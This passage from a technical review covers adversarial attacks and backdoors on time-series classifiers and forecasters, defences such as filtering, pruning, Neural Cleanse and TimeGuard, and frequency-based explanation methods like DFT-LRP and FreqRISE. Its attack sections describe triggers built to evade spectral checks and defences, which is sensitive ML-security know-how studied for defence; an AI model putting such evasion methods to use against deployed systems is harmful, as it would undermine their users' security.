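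*Fre-CW* assumes that forecasters concentrate on low frequencies. On ETTh1, adding its frequency loss to the attack brought forecasts slightly closer to the attacker's target. The mean absolute error relative to that target fell from 0.349 to 0.340 for PatchTST and from 0.331 to 0.316 for DLinear, a linear model. The gain was no smaller for the linear model, so it probably comes from the form of the loss rather than from frequency features inside the forecaster. As in *FreDF*, the new loss changes both the norm and the domain.

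### What a successful attack proves

A successful perturbation shows that the model is sensitive to that change, and sensitivity is the weakest of the four senses of learning a frequency feature. For example, if an attacker adds any wave with a high enough peak at midnight, the detector that reads only the household's midnight value will miss the dip. An attack confined to one frequency can therefore succeed against a model that computes nothing about frequency.

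A successful backdoor is even weaker evidence about the original model, because the attacker's training may have created the sensitivity to the trigger. A more informative experiment would use a wave with one frequency and a random phase as the trigger. If the retrained network responded to the trigger at phases it had never seen, but not to equally strong waves at neighbouring frequencies, it would have learned something close to a frequency feature, though only because the task required it.

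### Filters and checks on spectra

A low-pass filter is the simplest defence. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024) tested a Gaussian filter, which smooths the series, against attacks built with Fourier transforms. The filter removed the high frequencies these attacks use, whereas adding random noise only masked them. Filtering should also weaken SFAttack, which changes the frequencies that a low-pass filter removes, but Gu and colleagues report no such test. Filtering fails against the universal attack of Coda and colleagues, and it discards any high-frequency information that the classifier needs.

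A related defence transforms each input, for instance by compressing the audio, and flags it if the prediction changes a lot. Coda and colleagues measured how well this detects attacks using the AUC, the probability that the defence ranks a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On speech, the average AUC was 0.57 for their own attack, compared with 0.83 for the standard universal attack and 0.72 for FGSM.

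Other defences inspect the spectrum itself, like the detector for image triggers that Huang and colleagues cite to support their claim about frequency features. *3S-Attack* (2025), also on images, explains that such checks work because most designers of triggers ignore the spectrum. Its own trigger accounts for the spectrum and evades these checks, but two other defences still catch it, including one that looks for unusual groups in the network's activations.

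### Repairing a classifier

Defences against backdoors can also change the model. Huang and colleagues pruned 30% of each classifier's neurons and then trained it further on clean data. Across seven datasets, FreqBack's success rate fell from 95% to 71%, and accuracy on clean data fell by 11 points. They conclude that FreqBack resists the defence, but PGD's success rate fell by a similar amount, from 83% to 57%, so FreqBack's lead after the defence comes mainly from its higher starting rate.

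They also tried Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger for each label and flags the label whose trigger is unusually small. It identified the attacker's label in 3 of 15 classifiers, and in 10 of 15 when they guided the reconstruction with the heatmap. The heatmap helped the defender far more clearly than it had helped the attacker, probably because it steers the reconstruction toward the kind of trigger FreqBack builds. The paper doesn't give the rate of false alarms on clean classifiers. Even after further training to remove the backdoor, the trigger still worked at least 90% of the time in five of the ten classifiers.

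Adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training data, is the main defence against perturbations in time series classification. It takes a lot of computation because the defender has to generate attacks throughout training. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, instead alters the training series with five kinds of data augmentation, each of which adds at most 14% to the computation. Combining all five defended better than adversarial training with PGD and also improved generalisation. *INTARG* (2026) notes that defences for time series models often trade robustness against accuracy and computation.

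### Defending forecasters

Backdoors in forecasters are harder to find. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang et al., 2026) adapted 13 defences from classification and identified two reasons why many of them fail. The attacker usually alters only some of the channels, so checks on whole examples cover mostly clean data. And a forecaster learns the triggered examples about as quickly as the clean ones, so the training loss doesn't reveal them. One of the failed defences is called "Spectral", but it analyses patterns in the network's activations rather than signal frequencies.

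Their own method, TimeGuard, evaluates each channel separately and begins training on the windows it rates most reliable, without using frequencies. It avoids groups of windows that resemble each other too closely, since triggered windows tend to be alike. It also favours windows where a second network can reconstruct the past from the future, because a backdoor links trigger to target only in the forward direction.

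The table shows results on road traffic data for a version of FreqBack adapted to forecasting. A larger distance from the attacker's target means a better defence. PDB, the strongest of the earlier defences, plants a harmless backdoor of its own and needs some trusted clean data.

| Defence | Error on clean inputs | Distance from the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| Spectral | 18.8 | 14.0 |
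| PDB | 19.5 | 26.0 |
| TimeGuard | 17.6 | 57.8 |

The forecasters in this test received only 12 past values, which give six nonzero frequencies and leave few options for a frequency-guided trigger. Distance from the attacker's target is also a flawed measure, because it can grow while the forecast is still wrong. Comparing triggered forecasts with the actual values would show whether the defence restores useful predictions.

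TimeGuard did less well on the ETTm1 electricity-transformer data, where it barely improved on PDB against an attack called BackTime and raised the clean error by 14%. When Nguyen and colleagues modified BackTime to evade TimeGuard's checks, the distance from the target on the traffic data fell from 39.3 to 30.6, which was still twice the undefended value.

Attacks on longer forecasts may be harder to remove. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended backdoors from 12-step to 720-step forecasts. They placed the triggers using time lags and correlations between channels, without frequency analysis. Of the defences they tried, only further training on half of the original training data removed the backdoor almost entirely, and this requires a defender to have that much trustworthy data. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) proposes a newer defence for forecasters with several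 channels.

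## Explaining a model's predictions by frequency

An explanation method takes a model's prediction and estimates how much each part of the input contributed to it. Most such methods give every time step a relevance score. This works if the evidence is local, such as one misshapen heartbeat among normal ones. It works less well for a rhythm, because the relevance is spread over the whole series.

Suppose a model measures the strength of the daily wave in the household series 5, 5, 5, 1, 5, 5, 5, 1 with two filters in quadrature. The filters give $c=0$ and $s=8$, and the model's output is $f=c^2+s^2=64$. Integrated Gradients, a standard explanation method, multiplies each value by the average gradient along a straight path from an all-zero series to the real one. It gives each noon reading a relevance of 40, each midnight reading −8 and the other readings 0, which add up to 64. If the household's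 whole pattern came six hours later, the output would be the same, but the scores would move to other hours. Most people would nevertheless conclude from the original scores that the model responds to heavy use at noon.

### Adding a Fourier layer to a trained model

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, move such scores from time steps to signal frequencies without retraining the model. Their method, DFT-LRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output back one layer at a time. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, it receives a proportional share of that unit's relevance:

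$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}R_j$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. DFT-LRP then works as follows:

1. It places an inverse DFT in front of the trained model. The extended model receives Fourier coefficients, turns them back into samples and gives the same output as before.
2. It runs LRP back to the samples, which gives a relevance $R_n$ for each value $x_n$.
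3. It splits each $x_n$ into waves. The coefficient $X_k$, with phase $\varphi_k$, contributes $\frac{|X_k|}{N}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\right)$.
4. It divides each $R_n$ among the frequencies in proportion to these contributions, and adds up each frequency's shares:

$$R_k=\frac{|X_k|}{N}\sum_n\cos\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\right)\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

The paper puts a minus sign before the phase and omits the scale factor, but with the DFT as defined here, the scores add up correctly only without the minus sign and with the scale factor.

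The extra layer can also use scores from other methods, including the Integrated Gradients scores above. For these scores, $R_n/x_n=8\sin(\pi n/2)$. The daily wave contributes $2\sin(\pi n/2)$ to each sample, so its relevance is $\sum_n 16\sin^2(\pi n/2)=64$. The constant level and the twelve-hour wave get zero relevance, so the frequency explanation describes exactly what this model computes.

### Voices and heartbeats

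Vielhaben and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to tell men's voices from women's in recordings of spoken digits. The network given the raw waveform reached 92% accuracy, while the one given the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients reached 98%, another case in which precomputed frequencies helped.

With DFT-LRP, the two networks' relevance scores could be compared on the same frequency scale, and their average correlation was only 0.43. The frequency network relied mostly on the fundamental frequency of the voice, about 85 to 155 hertz for men and 165 to 255 hertz for women. The waveform network also used harmonics, which are whole-number multiples of the fundamental. For women's voices, the frequency network also gave high relevance to noise at 18 to 20 hertz. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between training runs, which could be measured by correlating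 the relevance scores of two waveform networks with different starting weights.

The researchers also planted a shortcut by adding noise to every spoken zero in the training data for a digit classifier. The classifier then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. The frequency explanation placed most of the relevance below 50 hertz, where the noise was. The paper's claim that only a frequency explanation can reveal such a shortcut is too strong, because the time explanation also gave relevance to the silence before and after the word, which should make anyone suspicious.

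The third case is a network that sorts single heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For 44.3% of the test recordings, the highest relevance fell on $k=0$, the mean of the signal, which cardiologists do not use. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a shortcut.

But the mean can receive high relevance even when the model never computes it. Suppose a model returns the household's first noon reading, 5. The formula gives 4 to the constant level, which is the mean, 2 to the daily wave and −1 to the twelve-hour wave. The same could happen with heartbeats if the recordings lie well above zero. Changing only the flat stretches of a recording would test this, because it would alter the mean but not the main spike. A network that relies on the mean should then change its answer.

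This kind of shortcut is plausible in some medical data. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (Rezaei, Halev and Liu, 2025) examined networks that distinguish adults from newborns using pulse, heart and breathing signals. The signals' means differed considerably between the two groups, and one network's frequency explanation highlighted the mean.

### Masking frequencies and watching the output

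LRP needs access to the network's internals. FreqRISE, a method from Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, needs only its outputs. It keeps or deletes each Fourier coefficient at random with equal probability, transforms back to samples and records the model's score for the class in question. With $Q$ random masks, the relevance of frequency $k$ is

$$R_k=\frac{2}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}M_{qk}\,\hat y(M_q),$$

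where $M_{qk}$ is 1 if mask $q$ keeps the frequency and 0 otherwise. This is the average score over the masks that keep it. Brüsch and colleagues used 3,000 masks on synthetic data and 10,000 on spoken digits, where they drew coarser masks and smoothed them.

The faithfulness test deleted the most relevant 5% to 50% of the features and tracked the probability of the true class. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better. For digit recognition, FreqRISE scored 0.119 with whole-series frequencies, against 0.128 for LRP and 0.150 for Integrated Gradients. With short-time Fourier coefficients, FreqRISE improved to 0.076. For telling men from women, it was slightly better than the other methods on whole-series frequencies (0.226) but not on short-time coefficients (0.230, against 0.212 for Integrated Gradients).

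FreqRISE assigns every frequency a nonzero relevance, so its charts look noisy. On the synthetic data, Brüsch and colleagues reduced the noise by keeping only the top 0.3% of values. That is about 4 of the 1,281 frequencies, and 4 is also the most that any label involved. A user who didn't already know how many frequencies mattered couldn't choose the threshold so well.

*FLEXtime* masks frequency bands instead of single coefficients. A bank of 32 to 256 filters splits the series into equally wide bands, and each band $l$ gets a weight $m_l$ between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then chooses the weights that minimise

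$$-\log \hat y_c(m)+\lambda\max\left(\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}m_l-r,\;0\right).$$

The first term keeps the predicted probability of the explained class $c$ high, and the second penalises keeping more than a share $r$ of the bands, usually 5% or 10%. The faithfulness test here keeps only the 10% most relevant frequencies and records the average probability of the true class, so higher is better. These are four of the six tasks:

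| Method | Spoken digits | Sleep stages | Seizures | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random frequencies | 0.207 | 0.289 | 0.819 | 0.811 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.604 | 0.714 | 0.937 | 0.715 |
| FreqRISE | 0.858 | 0.638 | 0.933 | 0.862 |
| FLEXtime | 0.907 | 0.746 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The last two columns are weak evidence of how well the methods work, since random frequencies score almost as well and beat Integrated Gradients on heartbeats. FLEXtime also had an advantage, because its developers tuned its filters on validation data using the same faithfulness score.

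FLEXtime's results on sleep recordings are easier to interpret. Averaged over many recordings, the explanations for one stage of light sleep peaked near 3 and 13 hertz. The second peak matches sleep spindles, which are bursts of brain activity at 12 to 14 hertz. The explanations for deep sleep peaked near 2 hertz. In a direct check on a recording of the word "six", the network still recognised the digit when it received only the high frequencies that FLEXtime had highlighted.

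*Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) presents SpectralX, which explains a prediction by selecting regions of the signal's short-time Fourier transform. To select each region, it replaces ten random regions at a time with a steady background taken from the signal, and repeats this 2,000 times. Its best variant combines how much removing a region hurts the prediction with how much adding it to the background alone helps. Across nine datasets and three classifiers, faithfulness, measured as the fall in class probability after removing the top region, was 0.154 (SD 0.08) for time-frequency regions and 0.147 (SD 0.04) for stretches of time.

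Chung and colleagues point out that removing a stretch of time deletes every frequency in it, so matching that effect by removing a single band is an achievement. But the difference is too small to show which domain is better. Explanations that used both time and frequency were more stable than those that used time alone. When the researchers added noise, 72% of the top time-frequency regions stayed the same, compared with 57% of the top stretches of time.

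### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend Integrated Gradients to any invertible, differentiable transform $T$, including those with complex coefficients. For coefficients $z=T(x)$ and a baseline $\hat z$, the score is

$$R_k=2\int_0^1\mathrm{Re}\left[\frac{\partial (f\circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_k}\,(z_k-\hat z_k)\right]dt,$$

with the derivative taken along the straight path from $\hat z$ to $z$. For the DFT, this gives the same scores as passing ordinary Integrated Gradients through the layer of Vielhaben and colleagues. The new formula matters more for other decompositions, such as the split into trend and seasonality that Kechris and colleagues use to explain a time series foundation model.

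They tested the method on a network they had built by hand, so they knew how it worked. It has a low-pass and a high-pass filter, each followed by a ReLU and an average, and it separates waves near 1 hertz from waves near 4 hertz. The time explanation highlighted points at regular intervals without making the reason clear. The frequency explanation correctly put the relevance at 1 or 4 hertz. This is good evidence that the method works on a network that does compute frequency features.

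*FreqLens* (2026) criticises earlier frequency-based forecasting models, including FEDformer and FreTS, for not showing which frequencies drive their forecasts.

In *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) extend FLEXtime's learned mask to short-time Fourier and wavelet coefficients. Their method, XACT, also favours smooth masks and can penalise relevance where the signal has almost no energy. In one recording of dreaming sleep, it highlighted activity near 5 hertz about 10 seconds in, which a whole-series spectrum could not have located in time. No method performed best on every measure.

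On sleep recordings, restoring coefficients in order of the relevance FreqRISE assigned them quickly raised the average probability of the true class to 0.95, although the network is only 80% accurate on complete recordings. FreqRISE had apparently found subsets of coefficients that push the network toward the right label, much as an adversarial perturbation pushes it toward a wrong one. A high faithfulness score of this kind therefore doesn't show that the network used those frequencies in its original prediction.

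### A frequency chart for any model

Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, point out that one can rewrite and explain a model in terms of any reversible transform, not just the DFT. The model need not compute that transform. For example, a frequency explanation of the model that returns the first noon reading is a neat chart with three frequencies, although the model has no frequency feature beyond sensitivity. *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring* (2026) objects that the basic problem of attribution "still exists, just in a different space".

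The chart is neat because the household data contain only three frequencies, counting the constant level. The formula for $R_k$ includes the amplitude $|X_k|$, so a frequency absent from the data gets no relevance whatever the model does. Rezaei and colleagues note more generally that methods that compare the input with a zero baseline favour strong frequencies.

One reply is to compute the explanation in several bases and see which gives the most concentrated one. Vielhaben and colleagues measured concentration on spoken digits by entropy, which is lower when fewer features hold most of the relevance. For LRP, the entropy was 6.00 over frequencies, 6.69 over time steps and 7.26 over short-time coefficients, so they ranked frequencies as the most informative. But an even spread over $n$ features has entropy $\ln n$, which is 8.99 for 8,000 time steps and 8.29 for 4,000 frequencies. If the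 paper used natural logarithms and counted each frequency once, the difference in the number of features lowers the entropy by 0.69, which accounts for the whole gap between time and frequency.

Rezaei and Liu criticise entropy for the same reason and propose a sparsity measure that takes length into account. It runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single relevant feature. They applied DeepLIFT, a method related to Integrated Gradients, to a network trained on engine noise. Sparsity was 0.92 over frequencies and 0.58 over time steps. Deleting the relevant frequencies changed the predicted label in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for the relevant time steps. For heartbeats, most methods gave the sparsest explanations in terms of the change from each value to the next, so frequency doesn't always give the sparsest explanation.

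An explanation's sparsity still depends on the data as well as the model. For recordings of hand movements, the frequency explanation was unexpectedly the sparsest, and Rezaei and Liu suspect this is because the data have only a few non-negligible frequencies. Repeating the comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the sparsity comes from the data.

Rezaei and colleagues try to detect when time and frequency explanations describe different things. The uncertainty principle limits how concentrated a series and its DFT can both be. If $N_t$ samples and $N_f$ coefficients are nonzero, then

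$$N_tN_f\geq N.$$

For example, a series of 1,000 samples can't have both 20 nonzero samples and 5 nonzero coefficients. The researchers compute the two explanations separately and check them against a version of the bound that ignores small values. If the pair breaks the bound, they conclude that the explanations highlight different features and that users should see both. In forecasts of pedestrian counts, the time explanation highlighted the latest value, while the frequency explanation highlighted a seasonal cycle.

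This conclusion doesn't always follow. For the model that returns the noon reading, the time explanation has one nonzero entry and the frequency explanation has four, at $k=0$, 2, 4 and 6. The product of these counts is 4, below the bound of 8, yet the model uses a single feature. The bound fails because the frequency scores include the data's amplitudes, so they are not the DFT of the time scores. In the experiments, plain gradient explanations never broke the bound. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradient has no baseline. A simpler reason is that the gradient over frequencies is the DFT of the gradient over samples, up to scale and the sign of the phase, so the theorem guarantees the result.

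### Unnatural inputs and lost timing

Masking a frequency can create values outside the range of the original series. Removing the twelve-hour wave from the household series leaves daily readings of 4, 6, 4 and 2 kilowatts, with 6 at noon, although the household never used more than 5. If the model's output changes, the cause could be the missing wave or the unfamiliar peak.

*FLEXtime* gives an example from a recording of the spoken word "one". Setting every coefficient outside 124 to 130 hertz to zero created oscillations in the first 2,800 samples that weren't in the original, while an ordinary filter for the same band did not. Smoother filters and SpectralX's background reduce such artefacts, but neither guarantees that the modified input resembles the training data. The 2020 paper *timeXplain* ends by calling for a technique to detect and remove the effects of such artefacts.

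Explanations that use frequencies computed over the whole series also lose timing. Chung and colleagues built a dataset in which one class has a slow oscillation followed by a fast one, and another has them in reverse order. A chart of relevant frequencies looks much the same for both classes. Versions that compute frequencies in short windows keep the timing but have lower frequency resolution. In a synthetic test by Vielhaben and colleagues, the network had to detect which of four frequencies, 5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles per series, were present. DFT-LRP over the whole series put 94% of the positive relevance on the right frequencies. The share fell to 36% with windows a tenth as long as the series, partly because the slowest wave completes only half a cycle in such a window.

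### Tests with known answers

Synthetic data allow a more direct check of whether an explanation is correct. When Brüsch and colleagues trained a network on a noisy version of the four-frequency task, FreqRISE always ranked the right frequencies highest. LRP got 64% of them right and Integrated Gradients 52%, though both had scored 99% with little noise. Frehr and colleagues used pairs of telephone tones hidden among distracting tones. The two coefficients that XACT ranked as most relevant were the right ones 97% of the time, compared with 93% for FreqRISE and 84% for LRP.

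These tests assume that the network uses the features that define the labels, but Rezaei and colleagues found a convolutional network that responded to a distracting frequency unrelated to the classes. The explanation highlighted that frequency. The usual scoring would count this as an error, although the explanation was right about the network. Chung and colleagues' synthetic test has a different weakness, because it ranks the true features by their strength in the data, which rewards any method that favours strong frequencies.

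A frequency explanation also suggests an experiment that could show more than the chart does, which is to shift the phase of the highlighted band in the input without changing its amplitude. A model that uses the band's strength should give the same answer, as $c^2+s^2$ does. Shifting the daily wave by half a cycle lowers the output of the model that returns the noon reading from 5 to 1.
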